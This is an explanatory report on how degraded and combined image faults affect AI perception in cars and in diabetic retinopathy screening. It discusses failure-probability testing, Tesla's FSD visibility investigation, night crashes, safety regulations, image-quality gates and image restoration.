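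*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A worst-case search can find failures without data on how often the conditions occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to converge on a single failure. TESTNAV reduces this problem by keeping a varied set of combinations. But it ranks them by similarity to the original rather than by likelihood, so it can't identify the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure.

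In an invented example, combination X lowers a model's accuracy by 40 percentage points and occurs in 1 of every 100,000 frames, while combination Y lowers it by 8 points and occurs in 1 of every 20. In 100,000 frames, X causes 0.4 extra errors on average and Y causes 400. A search for the largest loss would rank X first, but an estimate based on likelihood would rank Y first.

Sampling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss X altogether. If a tester draws 10,000 frames at their natural rates, there is about a 10% chance that any of them has X. Importance sampling draws rare conditions more often and gives each of their results less weight to compensate. The tester could draw X once in every 100 frames, 1,000 times its natural rate, and divide the extra errors it causes by 1,000. About 100 of the 10,000 frames would then have X, enough for a rough estimate of the loss.

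According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), a method that estimates the probability of failure can handle all three tasks, because it also finds failures and can rank them by likelihood. The tester must know how likely the conditions are, and those figures are still missing for combined faults on the road. If X actually occurs in 1 of every 1,000 frames, the estimate of 0.4 extra errors is too low by a factor of 100, and testing more images would not correct it.

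A search result doesn't depend on these frequencies, but a search that finds no serious failure is only weak evidence of safety. A full test of 1,296 combinations covers only four corruptions, applied in one order and at a few fixed strengths, which differ between software tools. The model could still fail on real faults outside those combinations.

An assessor could use the two approaches together by asking the developer to search for harmful combinations and then estimate how often each one occurs. For night driving, the developer could use logs of exposure time, gain and speed to estimate a plausible range for this frequency. If the range for X is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 frames, X would cause between 0.04 and 40 extra errors per 100,000 frames. Even the highest figure is a tenth of the 400 errors from Y, so the developer should fix Y first unless an error under X is more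 than ten times as dangerous as one under Y.

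## Degraded images in driving systems on the road

When a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the danger depends mostly on how long the error lasts and how much room the car has left to stop. An error in a single frame rarely causes a crash, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later.

### From a missed detection to a collision

A driving system usually brakes for an object it has tracked over several frames, rather than for a single detection. The detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one moving object. The system uses this track to estimate the object's speed and predict its path, and it brakes if that path crosses the car's own. Some newer systems use one network for several of these steps, but it still needs more than one frame to tell a walking pedestrian from a standing one.

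At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 m every second, so half a second of delay costs about 7 m. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 m ahead, the system needs 0.5 seconds to start braking, and the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s² on a dry road. The car travels 6.9 m before braking and 12.1 m while braking, and stops 1 m short of the pedestrian. If a poor image adds another half second, only 6.1 m remain for braking:

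Impact speed = √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 6.1) = 9.8 m/s, or about 35 km/h

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h even without the extra delay in detection, and at 41 km/h with it. Rain at night can therefore both delay detection and lengthen the braking distance, but a benchmark that scores images measures only the effect on detection.

The tracker can turn a modest loss of detections into a long delay. To avoid braking for reflections, a simple tracker might wait until the detector has found an object in three successive frames. If the detector finds the object in a share p of frames, independently each time, the average wait is:

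Frames needed = (1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

If detections are independent from frame to frame, a tracker that requires three in a row takes an average of 3.7 frames to confirm an object at a detection rate of 90% and 24.4 frames at 40%. At 30 frames a second, the difference is about 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 10 m. A tracker that requires only three detections in any five frames would react sooner but would also accept more false objects.

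Prediction is less accurate when the boxes are slightly out of place, which often happens when blur softens an outline. If each position is off by about 0.3 m, a speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart is off by about 4 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. With positions half a second apart, the error falls to about 0.8 m/s, but the car has travelled 7 m by then.

A system can also detect a pedestrian and still fail in the later steps. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and after each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The investigators examined perception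 in detail, but the case doesn't establish compound degradation as a cause. Although the road was dark, the car had detected her in time to brake.

### When later frames repair an error

If a detector finds a pedestrian in only 40% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian ten frames in a row is 0.6 to the power of 10, or 0.6%. Ten frames take a third of a second. A detector that scores poorly on single images can therefore still be useful in a moving car.

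A detector's misses are close to independent only when their cause changes from frame to frame, as shot noise does. Fog, low sun, dirt on the lens and darkness last for seconds or longer. If the sun hides a pedestrian for two seconds, the detector may miss the pedestrian in all 60 frames for the same reason, while the car travels 28 m.

Combined faults can also cause a repair that works for one of them to fail. Averaging several frames reduces noise, for example, but the program has to line up the pedestrian in each frame, and blur removes some of the sharp detail it uses to do that.

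If a tracker detected a car ahead before the fault began, it can continue the track without new detections by predicting that the car will keep moving at the same speed. But if that car brakes at 6 m/s², it will be 3 m closer than predicted after one second and 12 m closer after two. The tracker has no track to continue for an object that first appears during the fault.

A 40% miss rate over 1,000 frames could mean 400 scattered misses or 400 in a row, which at 30 frames per second is about 13 seconds without a detection. To relate image quality to collisions, testers therefore need to measure how long runs of misses last, ideally on video in which image faults persist as long as they do on the road.

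### Detecting a blocked or blinded camera

A car can reduce the danger if it detects a problem with its camera. A patch of the picture that stays the same while the car moves suggests dirt on the lens. A large white area suggests glare, and a general lack of sharp edges suggests fog or blur. A developer can also train a network on labelled examples to recognise poor visibility.

These checks have gaps. A patch of dirt is hard to recognise while the car stands still. A snow-covered field has few edges even in clear air, so a lack of edges doesn't always mean poor visibility. A check that measures only brightness misses motion blur, and the model's confidence often stays high on degraded images.

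A monitor that checks each type of image degradation separately can miss harmful combinations. Suppose it raises an alarm when sharpness falls by half or when noise doubles. A frame with 40% less sharpness and 80% more noise passes both checks, though it may be harder to interpret than a frame that fails one of them. A better monitor would estimate how far away the detector can currently find a pedestrian, but training it would require images with realistic combinations of faults.

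False alarms also limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor detects 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 justified alarms and 1,998 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A developer can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss more real cases or detect them later.

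Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it, has a monitor of this kind. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asks for the correct alarms, false alarms and misses of two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and how many detections were missed as a result. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

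### Slowing down or handing over

Once a car's software detects that its detection range is short, it can slow the car down. With the braking and half-second delay from the earlier example, a car that can detect a pedestrian at 20 m can stop in time from about 52 km/h. If the distance falls to 12 m, the safe speed is about 38 km/h.

This works best when visibility worsens gradually. A car that drives over a hilltop into low sun, or into a cloud of dust, may already be too close to whatever is hidden there. Hard braking on a motorway also risks a collision with the traffic behind, whose drivers may see just as poorly.

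Handing control to the driver takes time as well. A driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and act will travel 42 m at 50 km/h and 100 m at 120 km/h. Glare or fog may also impair the driver's view. NHTSA asks Tesla to state separately how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and then disengage.

The driver's expectations affect this delay too. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify public statements including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and a company post claiming that it can drive in "whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to watch the road when the image gets worse, so will probably need longer to take over.

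### What radar and lidar can add

Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so they don't depend on daylight. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that the conditions that impair Tesla's cameras have little effect on either sensor. This is mostly right for radar in fog, but wrong for lidar.

Car radar typically uses waves about 4 mm long, so fog droplets, which are a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, have almost no effect on them. Lidar uses infrared light, which fog scatters about as much as it scatters visible light, and the pulse crosses the fog twice. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, about 3% of the light is left after a round trip to an object 30 m away. Dust also scatters lidar pulses, and direct sun adds stray light to the detector.

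Rain affects radar more than fog does, because raindrops are much closer than fog droplets to the radar's wavelength in size. Raindrops weaken the signal and send back false echoes, and wet snow on the sensor's cover can block it. Radar also produces a coarse picture. It receives echoes from bridges, signs and barriers as well as from stopped cars, and some systems give little weight to stationary objects so that the car doesn't keep braking for harmless ones.

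According to Jalopnik, Musk defended removing radar by writing that it had come to reduce the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole system. A poor second sensor can do this, as the darkened camera images did when BEVFusion combined them with lidar data. That is a reason to weight each sensor according to the situation, but it doesn't show that cameras alone are enough in fog.

A second sensor is less useful than the sensors' separate failure rates suggest when the same cause can make both fail. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail in 1% of frames. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 frames. If fog causes half of each sensor's failures and always affects both at once, both fail in at least 50 of every 10,000. MapBench's results for pairs of sensor faults suggest that little performance may remain when both sensors fail.

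### Adapting the model while the car drives

A perception model can also adjust itself to the images it receives. In *Improving Robustness against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) used those images to recalculate the averages in batch normalization, so that darkness no longer pushed a filter's responses far below zero.

A few images give unreliable averages, so Schneider and colleagues combined them with those from training:

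New average = (N × training average + n × current average) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of current images and N sets how much weight the training images keep. With N = 16 and 48 dark images, a filter that averaged 2.0 in training and 1.0 on the dark images gets a new average of (16 × 2.0 + 48 × 1.0) / 64 = 1.25. The method lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2% without labels. In that test, the corruption stayed the same while the network adapted.

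On the road, light and weather change, but successive frames look alike. If a car waits behind a white lorry, averages taken over recent frames soon reflect the lorry rather than the weather. Later methods also change the network's weights while it runs, which allows larger corrections but can let errors accumulate.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The network processed the *ACDC* images ten times, each time in the order fog, night, rain and snow. One method, TENT, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. The study's own method, CoTTA, learns from averaged predictions and regularly restores a few of the original weights. Scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

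| Method | Night, first pass | Night, tenth pass | Average over all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
| Recalculated normalization | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| TENT | 40.2 | 29.8 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 41.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 |

CoTTA gained about 2 points on average and less than 1 at night, while TENT lost a quarter of its night score over the ten passes. Recalculating the batch normalization averages also hurt performance, but this network uses little batch normalization, so the result doesn't contradict Schneider and colleagues' finding for ResNet-50. The images came from separate recordings and each shows only one condition, so the test only roughly resembles a long drive through changing weather.

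*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) came closer to compound degradation by introducing Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark that applies corruptions in pairs and changes them gradually over millions of images. All but one of the leading adaptation methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. Resetting an adapting network to its original state every 1,000 steps worked at least as well as the best of them. The benchmark uses everyday photographs rather than road video, but a car whose perception model adapts for hours would face the same danger.

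Adaptation can't recover a pedestrian that the camera didn't record. It also creates a problem for safety testing, because the network used in fog is no longer exactly the one the developer tested. Regular resets limit this drift but also discard what the network has learned about the current weather.

### The investigation of Tesla's software

The best official record of a driving system in poor visibility is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024) after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area with sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

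NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system didn't recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". A tracker's memory might have helped, but only with the vehicles that FSD had detected and then lost.

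Tesla began to develop an update to its monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. NHTSA believes the count may be missing some crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

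NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), where the agency would list owners' complaints, contains none. Seven of the nine crashes were identified through mandatory crash reports or the media. The nine crashes are therefore not enough to calculate a crash rate in poor visibility, and nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust.

Tesla said in April 2025 that a new method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. Working from the sensor's raw measurements could avoid losses in later image processing, but it can't remove the noise that glare adds. If a dark coat gives 100 electrons per pixel and the background gives 150, the difference of 50 is about four times the shot noise. If sunlight scattered by dust or a dirty windscreen then adds 10,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 50, but the noise rises to about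 100. A large object may remain visible because it covers many pixels, while a small or distant one can disappear. The agency's request for test results matters because this calculation doesn't show how well Tesla's method works in practice.

The second stage, an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA opened it with a document of the same title and date, which adds six recent incidents for analysis. The agency sent its detailed questions on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers, including those on the individual crashes and on photon counting, from 12 August to 23 September. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall but isn't a finding that a defect exists. After a crash in mid-October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*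 still described the investigation as under way.

Any of the nine crashes could have involved compound degradation, but this hasn't been established for any of them. The public documents list glare, fog and dust as examples, but don't specify which crash involved which, or whether any involved two at once, such as low sun shining through dust. Outsiders can't check, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

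Tesla's answers may not settle it either. The letter asks for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare separately. It defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear, and a footnote says that wipers may clear general rain, headlamps may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. A crash in rain and darkness with oncoming headlamps could therefore fall partly outside the definition, even though each of these remedies makes up for only some of the damage. At night, for example, headlamps light only part of the scene, and a shorter exposure loses detail in the shadows.

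### Fatal crashes at night

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue rules, examined two fatal night crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles*. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise system hit a stationary car on a motorway. BlueCruise uses radar as well as cameras, according to WardsAuto, so a second kind of sensor was not enough to prevent these crashes.

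The first crash was in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, at about 9:50 p.m., according to Newsday. The Ford was travelling at nearly 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Daily Herald reports that investigators found no evidence that the driver or the car's automated systems had tried to slow down or swerve. Another driver said the Honda's lights were off, but the evidence showed that at least one tail light had been on.

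From that speed, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 70 m to stop, and every half second of delay adds 17 m. A stopped car with weak lights is hard for a camera to detect at that distance in the dark, and radar may have discounted it because it wasn't moving. The reported findings are consistent with either explanation or both. The camera image in San Antonio may therefore have been dark and noisy, but the findings don't establish that it was.

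The second crash killed two people in Philadelphia at about 3:20 a.m. on 3 March 2024. The NTSB attributes it to the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction. It says cannabis possibly worsened the effects of the alcohol, and it links the distraction, probably by a phone, to overreliance on the system. The driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford's system permitted that speed. The NTSB's statement of the cause doesn't address image quality, so compound degradation is at most a possible factor.

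The NTSB responded with recommendations on performance standards, crash data, driver monitoring and speeding. Of these, better crash data would help most in studying combined faults, if it includes the camera frames, exposure times and gain from the seconds before impact. Without these, investigators can tell that a system failed to brake but not whether its images were too poor to show the obstacle.

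In a more recent case that remains open, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, just before midnight on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this or established that any visual limitation played a part. Darkness, flares and flashing lights make a combined fault possible, and the car's logs could show whether there was one.

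### What the safety rules require

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, as published in 2024, requires cars to avoid hitting a pedestrian test dummy in daylight and in darkness. In the dark tests, ambient light is no more than 0.2 lux and the headlamps are on low or high beam. A carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. In March 2026, Jalopnik still gave 2029 as the year it takes effect.

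The night test does not explicitly require a combination of faults, but it produces a mild one because real cameras also produce noise in the dark. The test adds little motion blur, since a dummy crossing at 5 km/h, 20 m ahead of the 1,000-pixel camera in the earlier examples, smears over only about 2 pixels in 30 ms. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog, smoke and a wet road, and the daylight tests avoid driving towards a low sun. A car can therefore pass without detecting a pedestrian through wet glass at night.

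The same rule requires the system to detect malfunctions, including performance loss caused solely by a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver with a light. This requirement covers mud on a camera better than glare or fog, which reduce what the camera can see without blocking it.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when no component is broken. A camera dazzled by the sun is working as designed, so the older standard for faulty electronics, ISO 26262, doesn't cover the danger. Under ISO 21448, the developer identifies "triggering conditions" that could lead to dangerous behaviour, reduces the risk from them, and searches for unknown ones. Low sun combined with a dusty windscreen can be such a condition, and the search methods in the previous section could help find more. The standard describes a process but doesn't set a compulsory list of combinations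 or a pass mark, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

UN and EU rules rely more on the operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, light and weather, in which a driving system is meant to work. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways without constant supervision. The system has to recognise conditions that shorten its detection range and respond to them, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car. At 120 km/h the car travels 333 m in that time, much further than anyone can see in thick fog, so the system has to keep driving safely while it waits.

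UN Regulation 171 covers systems like FSD, which the driver must supervise, and requires the manufacturer to declare the system's limits. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise when it is leaving its operational design domain and to reach a safe state. Both rules let authorities examine difficult weather, but neither prescribes a standard test that combines darkness, rain and glare. For ordinary automatic braking, the pedestrian requirement in UN Regulation 152 applies only at 2,000 lux or more and when the sun is not blinding the sensors, which are easier conditions than those in the US night test.

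A declared operating domain can also leave unclear which combinations of conditions it covers. According to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, a published guide for Tesla's robotaxi lists operation at different times of day and in moderate rain, fog or snow. A reader of that list can't tell whether Tesla has tested the car in moderate rain at night with oncoming headlamps. A regulator could close this gap without a new kind of test by requiring the manufacturer to state which listed conditions may occur together and give the measured detection distance for each permitted combination.

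## Degraded images in clinical AI in use

Diagnostic software can reject a poor image, or it can return a result that looks like any other but may be wrong. If it rejects the image, the patient needs another photograph or a trip to a specialist. A false "no disease" result can do more harm, because nobody has a reason to check it. Screening for diabetic retinopathy provides clear examples of both, since nurses and other non-specialists often take the photographs, and the software often has a separate output for images it can't read.

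### How an image-quality gate works

An image-quality gate is meant to make the software refuse an image rather than return a wrong result. Developers can build one by having specialists label images as gradable or ungradable and training a network to predict the label. The network then scores each new image, and the software refuses any that score below a threshold.

The specialists' labels depend on the criteria they use and how strictly each person judges. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) counted an image as gradable if at least 80% of it was visible and the blood vessels were clear up to their third branching. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) found that individual readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. A gate trained on the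 strictest reader's labels would reject images from far more patients than one trained on the most lenient reader's.

The threshold involves a trade-off, illustrated here with invented figures. A clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The disease is more common among patients with poor images, because age makes both more likely.

| Image quality | Patients | With disease | Found by the software | Missed |
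|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 60 | 57 (95%) | 3 |
| Borderline | 150 | 28 | 21 (75%) | 7 |
| Poor | 50 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 6 |

The next table compares no gate, a lenient gate and a strict one, with sensitivity (recall) in the last column.

| Gate | Patients refused | Healthy patients among them | Cases the software misses | Sensitivity on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84% |
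| Refuses poor images | 50 | 38 | 10 | 89% |
| Refuses poor and borderline images | 200 | 160 | 3 | 95% |

The strict gate's apparent safety depends on refused patients going on to see a specialist. If everyone with a positive result sees one but only half of the refused patients do, 20 of the 40 refused patients with the disease remain undiagnosed. Adding the 3 that the software misses gives 23 missed cases, compared with 16 without any gate. Under these assumptions, a gate finds more disease only if the share of refused patients who get a proper examination is higher than the software's sensitivity on their images, which here is 27 out of 40, or 68%.

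Real attendance can be much lower. At the health centre in Punjab where Duggal and colleagues tested their chosen software, 64 people were referred and 9 are known to have gone. The researchers reached 28 of the 64 by phone, so a few more may have gone. The harvest was the most common reason for not going. The referral rules covered people with signs of significant disease, and people told only that their photograph was unusable may be even less likely to travel.

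### Google's system in Thai clinics

The best-known account of a strict gate in use comes from Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using Google's retinopathy software in 11 clinics. They visited the clinics, in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

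Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses normally sent eye photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to 10 weeks for a result. Google’s software could in principle give one in less than 10 minutes. But the developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs.

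Nurses often photographed dozens of patients an hour in poor light. Beede mentions blur and dark areas among the faults in the images. Some photographs may have had both, but none of these accounts includes a count.

When a photograph was rejected, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. The software ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused further delays.

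The share of refused images can also understate the share of patients affected. When the software refuses 21% of photographs and each patient needs one of each eye, the share of patients with at least one refusal is 21% if the two photographs are always refused together, 38% if refusals are independent, and 42% if the two are never refused together.

In response, the researchers stopped automatically referring patients whose images were refused and had eye specialists review the images alongside the patients' medical records. Images could still be refused, but some patients avoided an unnecessary journey.

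A larger Thai study of the software's accuracy ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients at nine sites. The researchers referred 31.5% of patients for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, but the summary doesn't show how many of those referrals were due to ungradable images. They excluded patients whose eyes staff couldn't photograph at all. Google Research says the screening model has since provided more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia.

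### Gates that refuse too much or too little

Newer studies compare the software's refusals with the judgement of human graders, and the gates err in both directions.

| Study | Unit | Refused by the software | Ungradable according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system in India | Photographs | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| RetinaLyze in Denmark | Photographs | 0% | 18.6% |
| Software chosen by Duggal and colleagues | Eyes | 0.6% | 7.3% |

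For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites in India. The software rejected 947 of the photographs, but specialists found only 596 ungradable. At least 351 of the rejected photographs (37%) were therefore good enough for a specialist to read. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients.

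Google set this gate to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle adjust it. Under the screening rules, an ungradable eye leads to a referral, so a refusal doesn't end the patient's care, but a refusal rate of one in five still creates a lot of work for eye clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which the software refused 36% of images and the ophthalmologist refused 16%. In that study, using the software raised referrals by 72%.

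An image-quality check can also fail by accepting poor photographs. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested RetinaLyze, software that looks for red spots on the retina, in ten Danish general practices. RetinaLyze is meant to show a grey result when an image is too poor to assess. It never did so, although two experienced checkers judged 68 photographs ungradable.

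Every patient in the analysis also had a second examination at an eye clinic, with drops to widen the pupils. Because the correct answer came from that examination rather than from the photograph, the software's accuracy can be measured even on photographs that people couldn't read. Subtracting figures in the published tables gives 62 such ungradable photographs in the analysis. The software reported disease in 4 of them (6%), compared with 41 of the other 274 (15%). The clinic examination found retinopathy in four of the 62 eyes, and the software missed two of those.

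Poor images therefore seem to have made this software more likely to report a healthy eye. This is plausible because blur and darkness hide small red spots, but a difference this large could still be due to chance. The pneumonia classifiers in Chuah and colleagues' experiment erred in the opposite direction, raising more false alarms on corrupted images, so the direction of the error has to be measured for each product.

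In Punjab, graders found the photographs of 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and the software rejected 4 of those 50. Cataracts were present in 21 of the 50 eyes, and the software returned a result for all 21. No one can determine how many of those results were correct, because the graders had only the same photographs.

The sensitivity and specificity that Duggal and colleagues published for retinopathy in Punjab also appear to be swapped. They give a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, but the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so its sensitivity can't have been higher than 66%. The numbers fit if the sensitivity was 64.7% and the specificity was 99.6%, which would mean the software missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy. Its reported sensitivity for disease serious enough to need a referral was 78.9%.

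The results show that a company can advertise a quality check that hardly ever rejects an image. They don't rank today's systems, because these are different products and, as Krogh and colleagues point out, RetinaLyze uses an older method than most current software.

### How leaving out refused images raises the reported accuracy

With the strict gate in the invented example, sensitivity can be calculated in three ways. Among accepted images, the software finds 57 of 60 cases, or 95%. If refusals count as missed cases, it finds 57 of 100. If they count as referrals, 97 of the 100 patients with the disease are sent to a specialist, along with the 160 healthy patients whose images the gate refused. All three calculations are correct, but a clinic needs the refusal rate to interpret any of them.

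Krogh and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 73.7% on all photographs from real patients and 80.0% after excluding the ungradable ones. Only 19 photographs in the full set and 15 in the reduced set showed an eye with disease, so the true size of the gain is very uncertain. Specificity fell slightly, from 90.2% to 89.0%, because the software had raised few false alarms on the ungradable photographs.

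Many studies report only the more favourable result, which excludes lower-quality images. Brant and colleagues' sensitivity of 97.0% for severe disease applies to gradable photographs. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a Liberian study from 2026, measured accuracy only on photographs in the best of three quality grades. The middle grade included mildly blurred photographs in which the centre of the retina wasn't clear enough, and a busy clinic will produce many of these.

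*Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) excluded photographs with poor light or focus from its analysis of EyeArt, another retinopathy program. All the photographs came from one device under identical lighting, and only 4 of 1,996 were ungradable, all because of cataracts. Brant and colleagues' study used the same camera model, among others, so the camera alone doesn't explain why the rate of ungradable photographs in India was so much higher.

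Some studies also make a less visible exclusion, removing photographs on which graders disagree. Brant and colleagues used only photographs on which three graders reached a consensus, and Krogh and colleagues dropped those on which two ophthalmologists disagreed about the presence of disease. Such photographs are probably harder than average for the software too, and Krogh and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them may have made the accuracy look too high.

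These exclusions matter because patients whose images are refused differ from the rest. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites earlier work in which about half of patients with ungradable images had significant eye disease. A cataract, for instance, can make the photograph ungradable and also need treatment.

The size of the bias depends on how many patients are missing. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025) evaluated software that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis in 52,835 people. It left out another 542 eligible people (1% of the total) who had no documented X-ray result, for reasons it doesn't state. Tests confirmed or suggested tuberculosis in 382 of those screened. At the same rate, there would be about 4 more cases among the 542, so leaving them out can hardly have changed the results unless they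 had tuberculosis at a much higher rate. This reasoning doesn't rule out a large bias when a gate refuses 20% of patients.

### Restoring an image before the model reads it

Software can try to repair a poor image instead of refusing it, by removing noise, sharpening edges or brightening dark areas. A restoration network learns from pairs of images, one clean and one degraded, to predict the clean image from the degraded one. When the degraded image has lost detail, the network fills the gap with whatever was most common in its training data.

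Using a neural network to remove noise from a medical image can erase a small sign of disease. Suppose a noisy retinal photograph has a faint dark dot, and 95% of such dots in the training data were noise and 5% were real lesions. Many networks are trained to minimize the average squared error, so they learn to output the average of the possible clean images. Such a network will draw the dot at 5% of a real lesion's contrast, which makes it invisible. A generative network instead picks one plausible sharp image, which can omit the dot or show a clear lesion that the patient doesn't have.

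The difference hardly affects SSIM, because a dot 5 pixels wide covers only about 20 pixels in an image of a million. A restoration program can therefore raise the whole photograph's SSIM while removing the one detail that matters.

Combined faults make restoration harder because the repairs conflict. A simple sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours. This makes edges steeper but also multiplies independent noise by √(25 + 4), or about 5.4, so noise of 2% of the brightness range becomes nearly 11%. Removing the noise first avoids this, but may erase the faint detail sharpening was meant to bring out.

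Some evidence suggests that restoration helps with large structures. The 2020 work on simulating poor retinal photographs also included a network trained to correct them. Correction helped other programs trace the blood vessels and outline the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Both are much larger than an early retinopathy lesion, so the result doesn't show whether correction helps diagnose the disease.

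There is also evidence of harm. Lin, Yoon and colleagues' network missed more fractures in wrist X-rays when local contrast was strengthened. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed brain scans from incomplete measurements, an approach that would shorten the time in the scanner. When the organisers compared the entries with the full scans, they found that one had added a false blood vessel and another a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. The scans lacked data but weren't also blurred by movement, so the challenge doesn't show how often networks add false structures when several faults are present.

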